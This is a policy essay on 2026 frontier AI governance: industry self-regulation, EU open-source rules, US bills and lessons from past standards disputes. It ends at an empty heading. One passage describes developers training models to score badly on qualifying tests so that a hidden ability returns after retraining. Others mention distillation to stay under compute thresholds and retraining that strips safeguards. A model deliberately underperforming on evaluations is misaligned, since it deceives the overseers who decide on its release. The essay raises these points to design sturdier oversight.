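According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Bloomberg reported three days after Hassabis published his plan that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead with a standards body without government oversight. Stan (2026) relays in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft presidential order had failed to win enough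 support within the administration. The companies' body is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. OpenAI had confirmed earlier in September that it was working with the other two on such a body, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

A Chinese account of the same reporting, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, says that the draft order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved.

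The planned authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and certify independent auditors. It would also specify how companies should carry out safety promises they have already made. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this work, but some members of the working group thought it had too few resources.

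Meta and many open developers were not expected in the first round of evaluations, though they could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. They would then face rules their competitors had already written. Hassabis's plan had reserved board seats for open-source representatives, but it was still unclear who could join the new authority.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page agreement. Some press reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and others call it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Both names refer to the same document. Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that Trump used the first name when he posted the text, which has the second as its title.

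The accord asks each company that trains and deploys frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

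The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. But the signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

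Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the accord's six corporate signatories, are planning the authority, which is separate from the accord but would certify auditors of the kind it requires. If the accord used those auditors, the three companies could help decide who is qualified to audit them.

It makes sense that Zuckerberg and Huang signed the accord after opposing the draft order, because the accord leaves each company in charge of its own releases. Its four layers of controls could reassure customers that a company takes its own rules seriously, but they set no level of acceptable risk for an auditor to apply. They also work poorly for open-weight models because they depend on monitoring, which doesn't cover downloaded copies.

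In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball concluded that the United States would stick with self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a positive step in many ways but found that it left important questions open.

### How FINRA works, and what the AI body would lack

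Hassabis's plan and the industry's version are both modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that regulates American brokers, the firms that buy and sell shares for customers. A public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees FINRA.

Suppose a broker persuades a retired customer to put all her savings into risky shares. FINRA can investigate, fine the firm and ban the broker from the industry. The firm can't avoid this by leaving FINRA, because federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to be a member. If the broker thinks the ban is unfair, he can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

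The SEC publishes most of FINRA's proposed rules for comment and has to approve them before they take effect. It also inspects FINRA and can change its rules. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that public governors must outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board. Critics still worry that the public governors can develop conflicts of interest over time.

An AI body with no public regulator above it would lack most of this. A developer whose model failed the body's tests could leave it and release the model anyway, and a developer that never joined would not face the tests. Members would then lose business to less careful competitors, the problem that led Anthropic to weaken its promise to pause.

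No public authority would have to approve the pass mark. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would in effect decide how much risk the public should bear, though other members might join later. A small developer that failed the tests, or couldn't afford them, would have no public regulator to appeal to.

Rival companies that agree to delay products may be breaking competition law, even if they mean to prevent harm. Amodei asked for a narrow exemption so that developers could coordinate on safety standards. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of such requests from companies that were also lobbying for new regulations. He warned that people could see this as "moat digging", an attempt to keep competitors out.

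Without public supervision, a private body could be too weak to stop a powerful company but still strong enough to exclude small developers. If hospitals and insurers began to ask for its certificate, an open project without one might lose its users, while a large company could afford the certificate or have enough customers to do without it.

Its supporters can reply that the federal route is blocked and that a voluntary body could start developing tests now. A law could make the tests compulsory later, which is the order Hassabis proposed. This is a reasonable argument for starting the technical work, but a weaker one for letting the same companies set the level of acceptable risk, because that decision doesn't require a laboratory.

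The Council on Foreign Relations suggests using only neutral, non-industry money to define what "safe" and "tested" mean, and having companies pay for shared testing equipment through an engineering organisation such as MLCommons. The council's experts also want evaluators to have guaranteed access to models, because companies can currently grant or refuse access one release at a time. They warn that the evaluating body would become a target for spies because it would see every leading model before release.

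### Cohere's "cartel" charge

The Canadian company Cohere, which sells AI to banks, telecoms firms and defence ministries, was among the sharpest critics of the leading companies' plans. In *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the largest American developers of using fear to form a cartel. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few dominant companies writing them for everyone while also controlling how fast the technology develops.

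Gomez supports the charge with the history of credit ratings. In 1975, the SEC gave three rating agencies official status without publishing criteria for others to earn it. The agencies also collected their fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis of 2008. He also cites a 1985 exemption from European competition law. Car manufacturers had argued for it on the grounds that cars were complex and safety-critical, so they needed to control who sold and repaired them.

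The ratings example is a good warning about testers who depend on the companies they test. But a public regulator created the barrier, so government oversight alone would not have prevented the problem. Published criteria for joining would have helped more, together with income that did not depend on pleasing the companies under review. An AI standards body could adopt both, whoever supervised it.

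"Cartel" is a strong word for a plan to test models, since a safety test does not fix prices. Hassabis's version would also exempt less capable models and give open developers a voice. The charge is stronger against a coordinated slowdown, because an agreement among competitors to release new products more slowly is close to what competition law exists to prevent. Gomez could still be right about who should write the rules, but he has an interest too, because Cohere competes with these companies and received the lowest score in the December 2025 comparison of safety policies.

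In *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*, Karadeglia and Lord (2026) report that Gomez, Cohere's CEO, wants solutions to come from the public and government, in consultation with industry. He praised Trump for opposing calls for self-regulation, two weeks before Trump signed the accord and told the companies to police themselves. Senator Bernie Sanders also rejected voluntary industry standards and called for binding international rules. Huang instead criticized the industry's warnings about AI, calling them irresponsible.

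Several bipartisan bills in Congress would have required independent audits or evaluations before deployment, but none had become law by late November, according to Tam's *United States*. Some states had gone further. Illinois, for example, will require yearly independent compliance audits from 2028.

On 4 December, executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon attended the Buckingham Palace launch of the Dumfries House Principles, guidelines that King Charles III helped bring about. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes one principle, that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Applied to open weights, that could mean dividing responsibility between the original developer and whoever retrained or deployed the model. But the principles are not designed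 to shape future regulation, and they do not specify who would decide each party's share.

Australia has chosen a public regulator instead. Its government announced on 10 November that it would legislate safety duties for frontier AI companies operating in the country, including independent evaluation and rapid incident reporting, backed by significant penalties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet specified which companies and models the rules would cover.

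## Where have governments drawn the line between open and closed models?

The European Union and the United States have gone further than Australia in deciding which models their rules cover. The EU excuses open-source models from some paperwork, but those powerful enough to count as a systemic risk have the same duties as closed models. The White House has reportedly left open-weight models out of its voluntary testing programme. Different bills in Congress would promote American open models, keep Chinese ones off government devices, and require the government to review powerful models before their release.

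### What an open-source model escapes in the EU

*Article 53*, as amended in July 2026 and published online by the European Commission, requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to firms that build on their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

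Providers of open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties and don't have to appoint a representative. They still need the copyright policy and the summary, because publishing a model doesn't necessarily reveal what data went into it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who qualifies for the exemption. The guidelines don't bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

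Suppose a company in Chile trains a model called Heron (the company, the model and the figures are invented). Heron has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and learns from 10 trillion tokens. Training a model like this takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

6 × 70 billion × 10 trillion = 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations

Under the Commission's working test, a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ operations and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Heron meets both conditions, so Article 53 applies once the company offers it in the EU.

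To claim the exemption, the company has to publish Heron's weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model for free. It may require users to credit the company and, if the ban is proportionate, forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety. A licence that allows only research, or requires firms with more than a certain number of users to pay, does not qualify. The company can sell optional support, but if it offers Heron only through its own website, it can't charge for access or show paid advertisements there.

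This definition is looser than the usual meaning of open-source AI, because the company can keep its code and most details of its data private. But it is stricter than "open-weight", because many downloadable models restrict commercial use.

The guidelines even let the company verify users before they download Heron, provided it doesn't discriminate unfairly. This check is much weaker than the account checks on a closed model, because any verified user may legally pass Heron on to anyone.

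| Duty | Closed model, no systemic risk | Open-source model, no systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and training summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

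### Where the exemption ends

The company's next model, Heron 2, has 200 billion parameters and is trained on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. A model with these capabilities counts as having systemic risk, so its provider loses the exemption whatever the licence.

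The European Commission's *Recital 104* says that transparency and an open licence are not enough to exempt a model with systemic risk from its obligations. This seems right. Published weights are easier to inspect, which is a reason to require less documentation, but that doesn't make the model less useful to an attacker.

The company can estimate Heron 2's computing needs before training begins. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, even if training has not finished. It then has to evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyber attacks.

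The company can argue that Heron 2 does not belong in this class, but it has to supply the evidence. The Commission judges "most advanced" relative to the leading models of the day, so Heron 2 might fall outside the class if those models used a hundred times as much computing power and scored far higher. The company can't use its safeguards to argue for exclusion. Even removing dangerous biology from the training data would probably count only towards its duty to reduce risk. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

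The European Commission acknowledges that computing power is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, and the rules for counting it leave a gap. Developers must count the computing power used for fine-tuning and for generating private training data, but not the power used to train a "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from. A company could train a parent with 10²⁶ operations, distil it into a smaller model with 8 × 10²⁴, and publish the smaller one without triggering the presumption. The Commission would then have to notice how capable the smaller model was and designate it.

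### When someone else changes the model

A firm that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's working test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Its *General FAQ* says this happens only in exceptional circumstances.

One third of Heron 2's training compute is 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A hospital software firm that retrains the model on medical text with 10²³ operations is far below that threshold. A rival laboratory that retrains it with 7 × 10²⁴ operations becomes the provider of a new model with systemic risk and has to notify the Commission. The laboratory's documentation only has to cover its own changes.

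A modifier that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold as its cutoff instead. For a model with systemic risk, that cutoff is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. For the original Heron it would be only 3.3 × 10²², compared with 1.4 × 10²⁴ if the company had disclosed its training compute. A modifier can therefore become responsible after using much less compute if the original developer doesn't disclose this figure.

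The EU's one-third test measures how much retraining someone does, but dangerous changes often take little. The retraining attack in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment used only about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training, and ordinary safeguards failed after much less retraining than that. Someone would have to do roughly 600 times as much retraining as the attack used to become a provider under the EU test.

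The Commission set the line where it thinks the original provider can no longer reasonably foresee how a modification will affect systemic risk. This suggests that Heron 2's developer should foresee and answer for the effects of smaller changes, including users removing its refusals. That division is sensible, but it applies only to models with systemic risk, so nobody has a comparable duty for the original Heron, however someone retrains it.

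American states have mostly used liability to address the modification of models. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, reports that California, New York, Rhode Island, Massachusetts and Vermont had sought to codify or expand frontier developers' liability for misuse or modification by others. Many of these measures exempt models that are cheap or use little computing power. California's failed SB 1047 would have drawn the line based on how much the retraining cost.

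The commentary calls the resulting thresholds a "regulatory cliff". An open model just below a threshold faces few duties, but crossing it could expose the developer to unpredictable liability with no clear way to comply. This criticism is fair for open-ended liability but less convincing for the EU, where the developer of Heron 2 can at least follow the code of practice.

### The US testing framework of August 2026

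President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 calling for a voluntary programme to examine frontier models before release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the government would have access to models for up to 30 days before release. MeriTalk, which covers federal technology, reports that the 30 days come before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, so the review could start well before public release. The order rules out using the framework for mandatory licensing or permits, so a closed developer can decline.

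White House officials went through the finished framework with AI companies on 4 August. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report, emphasises that the tests would not apply to Chinese companies' open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes a policy that targets the best products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and exempts open models in general.

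The two accounts are compatible, since a general exemption would cover Chinese models too. Both rely on unnamed people. The White House had not published the text when the reports appeared, and Bloomberg added that it might stay private. It is unclear from the reports whether the exemption had an upper limit like the EU's, or whether it covered a closed model that its developer intended to publish later.

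The White House could justify the exemption by pointing out that open models trail the best closed ones, so an open model would rarely introduce an ability that the government had not already seen. But the lag may be short. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. On that estimate, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027.

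A review before release also matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because nobody can recall the weights if officials later find a dangerous ability.

### Three bills before Congress

The American AI Security Act would make review mandatory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. Developers of "covered" models would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access before release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyber attacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days for the review, with a possible 30-day extension.

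According to MeriTalk, a developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying a model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. If the final definition of a covered model includes open weights, this requirement could affect open models much more than closed ones. An open developer can't make users keep a filter, so a recommendation to add one might effectively prevent release.

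The Open-Source AI Leadership Act and the China FIREWALL Act both concern the government's own actions on open models. The first would have the Commerce Department encourage the use of American open models, partly by identifying what holds them back (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). *GT Voice: Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, objects that this bill would also require regular public announcements about the risks of models from "foreign adversaries", and calls this a double standard. The FIREWALL Act would restrict which models federal agencies may use.

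| | American AI Security Act | Open-Source AI Leadership Act | China FIREWALL Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets new duties | Developers of covered models | The Commerce Department | Federal agencies |
| Main effect | NSA review before release | Support for American open models | No Chinese open-weight models on government devices, or in software agencies buy |
| Progress in 2026 | Introduced on 10 November; sent to two House committees | Passed a House subcommittee on 1 September | Introduced on 1 October; sent to the House oversight committee |

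None of the three would stop a private American company from using Chinese open weights. The FIREWALL Act could still affect companies that sell to the government, because a supplier might drop a Chinese model from all its products rather than maintain two versions.

The midterm elections in November changed the prospects of all three. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Bills that haven't passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Gottheimer will then be in the majority, which should help a bill for mandatory review. But President Trump, whose June order rejected compulsory licensing, could veto it.

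Under a fourth proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, coverage does not depend on whether a model is open. The June 2026 draft put its main duties on companies that had trained the most powerful models and earned more than $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A volunteer project would be exempt under that test even if it published a very capable model.

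Its safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the bill sets duties based on what a system can do. It would also replace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Lau and colleagues relay a report that its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it so that stricter state laws would stay in force.

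### Exempting open models

If open models are exempt from a duty, a developer can avoid that duty by publishing its model's weights. Few leading companies would give away their best product to escape a 30-day review, but a company that already makes its money from hosting or support would lose less. This is a bad incentive, because a developer can no longer withdraw a model once its weights are public.

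The EU limits the problem by exempting open models only from documentation requirements and the duty to appoint an EU representative, and the exemption ends if a model poses systemic risk. Heron's developer saves some paperwork by publishing the weights but can't avoid a safety test. An exemption from testing needs an upper limit much more than an exemption from paperwork does.

The strongest argument for a broad exemption is that national rules can't control weights published abroad. Frank, in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, argues that foreign open models will stay available whatever the United States does to its own developers. He also warns that a licensing regime would effectively close all models. To prevent biological attacks, he wants Congress to strengthen biosecurity controls directly. Anyone who wants to make such a weapon still needs materials, equipment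 and laboratory skills, and society can control some of these.

Better controls on materials are worth having because they would help against both open and closed models. But Frank's argument about foreign weights holds only when foreign models are about as capable as the one the rule would delay. If an American company is about to publish the first open model that can plan a cyber attack without help, attackers have no foreign substitute yet, and a broad exemption would give up the review when it could achieve the most.

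### One test for everyone above a certain level

If open and closed models must pass the same test, developers are no longer rewarded for publishing weights. But regulators still need a rule for deciding which models to test, and developers can aim just below the threshold. A 2025 bill described by Biometric Update based its threshold on computing power. It counted open-source release as deployment and would have prohibited it unless the developer took part in a federal evaluation programme. If the bill left the same gap as the EU's rules for counting computing power, a company could stay below the threshold by training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs.

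A line based on capability is harder to avoid in this way, but a developer could train its model to score badly on the qualifying test. Users could then restore the hidden ability with a little retraining. Evaluators can guard against this by retraining the model themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They need the weights and more than a few days to do this.

Developers could also submit a modest model and improve it in small steps after it passes. The EU treats everything the original provider does to a model after its main training run begins as part of the same model, and requires the provider to keep assessing systemic risk throughout. The American AI Security Act would require a new review only after "substantial" modifications, so its effect would depend heavily on how regulators defined that word. Developers could also release models that nobody had fully checked if the NSA lacked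 the staff to finish reviews by the Act's deadline.

National laws can apply to foreign developers that want access to the market. The EU's rules apply wherever the provider is based, and uploading a model for Europeans to download counts as placing it on the market. The uploader is responsible, not the website that hosts the file. Heron 2's Chilean developer could try to avoid these rules by clearly excluding the EU in its licence. If a German company then sold a product containing Heron 2 in the EU, the European Commission would treat the German company as the model's provider.

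This is a clever way to stop businesses from importing an untested model, but it does much less about a person who downloads Heron 2 from a foreign website and runs it at home. That person can keep the copy even if the Commission orders the provider to recall the model. A common test would therefore protect customers of legitimate products better than it would prevent deliberate misuse. It would still delay dangerous releases by domestic developers, which would be most useful when no equivalent model was available abroad.

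### A safe harbour for releases that pass

In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published by the Manhattan Institute in October 2026, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose an antitrust safe harbour, which would protect AI companies from certain legal claims if they met set conditions. The companies want this protection so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would commit to publishing capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

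Lawmakers had already drafted this kind of protection. Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* proposed letting companies exchange information about AI security risks and coordinate on delays to reduce them, without breaking antitrust law. Gupta and his co-authors would also require companies to give the public something in return, which the amendment did not.

Because the trade is voluntary, a company can avoid the duty to publish by declining the antitrust protection. A company that accepts could still publish its weakest qualifying model or choose a lenient evaluator. If it feared that competitors would copy its models, it could deliberately fail the evaluation to keep them closed. If failing didn't end the antitrust protection, the company would keep that benefit without publishing anything. The evaluator would need to be independent, and the agreement would have to define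 how capable the published models must be.

Volunteer projects would get little from this bargain, since they have few secrets to share and no plans to coordinate releases. Protection from liability would help them more. If a laboratory's model passed an independent test that included hostile retraining, the law could shield the laboratory from claims over what others later did with the weights. That would provide the clear path to compliance that the AI Frontiers commentary says is missing. The commentary opposes restrictions based on speculative risks but accepts that governments could require outside evaluations before release, so even some strong supporters of openness might agree to it.

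The main danger is that the protection would continue after the test result was out of date. New retraining methods could make a model dangerous two years after it passed. A law could limit the protection to attacks that were known or foreseeable at the time of the test, require the developer to disclose later findings, and deny protection to anyone who had hidden a bad result.

Neither form of safe harbour would persuade a foreign developer that doesn't fear American courts. The Manhattan Institute's proposal relies on competition instead. It argues that Chinese open models win mainly on price, because many hosting companies offer the same weights and undercut one another. Regular American releases could bring the same competition to tested models, and a hospital might then choose one over an untested Chinese equivalent. The proposal also cites independent tests in which Chinese models were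 far easier than American ones to trick into ignoring their safeguards. That makes the switch more valuable for ordinary users, but an attacker looking for weak safeguards could still download the Chinese model.

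## How did earlier conflicts over technical standards end?

The dispute over AI standards repeats parts of earlier conflicts. Those over a medical-device standard and the Boeing 737 MAX were about how safe a product has to be and who may judge it. Three disputes over office document formats and the web were about whether a standard would suit free software or the companies that wanted to control it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act raised the question of which safety duties a volunteer project can carry.

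### How far must a device maker reduce risk?

The wording on acceptable risk that the draft European AI standard borrowed from ISO 14971, the medical-device standard, has already caused one long dispute.

Under the 2007 edition, a manufacturer set its own criteria for acceptable risk and reduced any risk that exceeded them. An annex described reducing risks to "as low as reasonably practicable", the British test that lets a firm weigh safety against cost. EU law required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Yet CEN had adopted the ISO text as a European standard, and manufacturers that followed it were presumed to comply with that law.

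National standards bodies voted on the text at ISO and CEN. The European Commission had no vote, but it controlled whether the standard carried a presumption of conformity. In October 2010 a routine review confirmed the standard by a broad majority. A month later the Commission formally objected to its use, according to the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014).

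CEN responded with a new edition that left the standard's core text unchanged but added annexes setting out where following the standard would fall short of the law. CEN's *Medical devices* (2012) lists seven such "content deviations". Under the law, manufacturers could not discard negligible risks, and they could not apply their own acceptance criteria until they had reduced every risk as far as possible and weighed all the risks against the device's benefit. They had to keep adding safeguards, regardless of cost, even after the first one had made a risk acceptable, unless a further safeguard would not improve safety.

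Suppose a second sensor adds €200 to the price of a hospital infusion pump and prevents one serious injury for every 10,000 pumps fitted with it (the figures are invented). That is €2 million per injury prevented. A manufacturer applying the British test might reject the sensor. The 2012 annexes would require the manufacturer to fit it, and to add a third sensor even if that prevented only one injury per 100,000 pumps.

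The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group objected that a strict reading gave manufacturers no point at which to stop, and that patients might lose access to affordable devices. Notified bodies are the organisations that check devices before sale. The group pointed to a recital in the same directive that called for taking account of "technical and economical considerations compatible with a high level of protection". It proposed that a manufacturer could stop once it met the harmonised standard for its type of device. If there was none, the manufacturer could use other recognised standards, and if those were also lacking, past data and the state of the art. In the example, the pump maker would fit a second sensor if the standard for pumps required one.

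This was a workable answer, but it came from interested parties. Twelve of the 18 people who wrote it represented manufacturers or their trade associations, and the other six worked for certifiers that manufacturers pay. Nobody represented patients. According to a notice on the cover, the Commission had not accepted the paper.

EU legislators settled part of the question in 2017. Their new regulation on medical devices kept the phrase "as far as possible" but defined it as the most that risk can be reduced without adversely affecting the balance of benefit and risk. The definition does not mention cost, but a pump maker could now leave out a third sensor if the sensor's false alarms would interrupt treatment too often.

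ISO and IEC revised the standard at about the same time. *ISO 14971 Ed.3*, a summary by Japan's medical device regulator, PMDA, dates the start of the project to November 2016 and publication to December 2019. Jos van Vroonhoven of Philips, who had helped write the 2014 paper, led the working group. Under the new edition, top management has to set a policy for choosing acceptance criteria, and the criteria have to reflect the law wherever the company sells the device. Van Vroonhoven explains in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* that the criteria must require risk reduction "as far as possible" where the law does. He maintains that no deviations from EU law remain. *Risk Management for MDR*, by the consultancy NAMSA, still finds one, because ISO's guidance lets a company leave negligible risks alone and the EU regulation does not.

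Under the final arrangement, set out in CEN's *Medical devices* (2021), the manufacturer still chooses the criteria, but its policy must ensure that they comply with the regulation. For diagnostic tests, the annex lists "as low as reasonably practicable", the phrase that had helped start the dispute, among the law's wordings. BSI, the British standards body, reports that the Commission added the amended standard to its official list in May 2022, which restored the presumption of conformity.

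The dispute lasted eleven and a half years and produced a clearer division of work, but no general level of acceptable risk. The law states the aim, the manufacturer sets criteria that have to meet it, and standards for particular devices supply many of the limits that an inspector can check. The AI draft copies only the manufacturer's part.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation had a numerical limit for catastrophic failures, but somebody first had to decide which failures were catastrophic, and on the 737 MAX, Boeing largely decided that itself.

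The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the plane pointing too high. In the original design, a false reading from one sensor could trigger the software. The FAA's ban on catastrophic single failures did not prevent this, because Boeing had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic. Boeing assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. One of its own test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic.

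A Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, and another operated by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019. The crashes killed all 346 people on board the two planes.

The FAA certified the aircraft, but a unit of Boeing employees did part of the checking on the agency's behalf under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. Good Morning America reported that critics saw a conflict of interest in this arrangement. Boeing paid the people who were supposed to represent the regulator. Pilots and passengers had no formal say in whether the aircraft was safe.

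The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames faulty technical assumptions, Boeing's lack of transparency, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by an FAA that had grown too close to the company. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the rules, which the committee took as evidence that the rules were inadequate. Its chairman, Peter DeFazio, called the aircraft "compliant and not safe". Democratic staff wrote the report, but the law that followed had bipartisan support.

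Congress passed that law in December 2020 and still allowed the FAA to delegate certification work. Manufacturers now have to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and any changes to them. The FAA approves the individual employees who act for it, and supervisors who interfere with them face civil penalties. Before the agency delegates a decision on a new kind of critical feature, it has to check the assumptions about how pilots will respond. This requirement directly addresses the mistake behind MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2021) described the law as a response to "cultural and structural" deficiencies in the delegation programme.

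Problems continued after the reform. The law set a deadline of December 2022 for certifying new airliners without a modern crew-alerting system. Congress lifted the deadline for two MAX versions that were going to miss it, in exchange for other safety improvements. In January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the panel's bolts.

The FAA has nevertheless returned some of Boeing's authority. It stopped the company from issuing airworthiness certificates, the final approval for each finished aircraft, for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternating weeks. According to the FAA (2026), the two made comparable findings on production quality over eight months, and Boeing took over all the certificates on 20 July 2026.

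This was a sensible way to test a delegate, because the regulator and the company did the same job under the same conditions. But the certificate confirms that an aircraft matches its approved design and is fit to fly, and MCAS was a flaw in the design itself. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of whether Boeing's employees would now catch another design flaw like MCAS.

A public agency oversaw Boeing the whole time and could ground its aircraft. The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would start without even that much public oversight.

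### Two document formats at ISO

The dispute over office documents began with purchasing rules. In 2005 Massachusetts announced that its state agencies would save documents in open formats, and it did not count Microsoft Office's format as open. The obvious candidate was the OpenDocument Format (ODF), which came from the free program OpenOffice. ISO and IEC approved ODF in May 2006 with no votes against.

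Microsoft, which risked losing government customers, took its own format, Office Open XML (OOXML), to the industry association Ecma International. Ecma approved it in December 2006 and submitted the specification, which ran to more than 6,000 pages, to ISO and IEC for a fast-track vote. IBM, Sun Microsystems and free software groups objected that having two standards for the same purpose defeated the point of a standard, and that nobody could review such a long text in a few months. They also found instructions that made sense only to someone who knew how old versions of Word behaved. Microsoft replied that billions of existing documents depended on those old features, and that customers should be able to choose between formats.

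Each country had one vote, cast by its national standards body. To pass, a text needed support from two-thirds of the "participating" countries, those active in the committee, and no more than a quarter of all votes could be against it. Abstentions did not count.

| | September 2007 | March 2008 | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating countries in favour | 17 of 32 (53%) | 24 of 32 (75%) | At least two-thirds |
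| All votes against | 18 of 69 (26%) | 10 of 71 (14%) | At most a quarter |
| Result | Failed | Passed | |

In September 2007, OOXML fell five votes short among the participating countries. About ten countries had become participating members in the preceding months, and most of them voted yes. Some national votes were also questionable. In Sweden, a Microsoft employee had offered business partners marketing help if they joined the national committee and supported the format. Microsoft called this an individual's mistake. The Swedish standards institute annulled its vote after finding that one company had voted twice.

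Delegates then met in Geneva for five days to deal with about a thousand proposed changes. They had time to discuss only a small share and settled most of the rest in a single paper ballot. Enough countries changed their votes for OOXML to pass. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, and the governing boards of ISO and IEC rejected the appeals. Thirteen members of Norway's committee resigned after their standards body voted yes against the wishes of most of the committee.

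Both formats survived. Microsoft added support for ODF to Office in 2009, and the British government chose ODF in 2014 for documents that officials share and edit, but most offices kept using Microsoft's formats. The vote gave Microsoft the ISO label that public buyers wanted. In return, Microsoft had conceded a cleaner "strict" version of OOXML, which helped win over doubtful countries, but for several years Office could save only the "transitional" version, which preserved the old features.

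### Patents on the web

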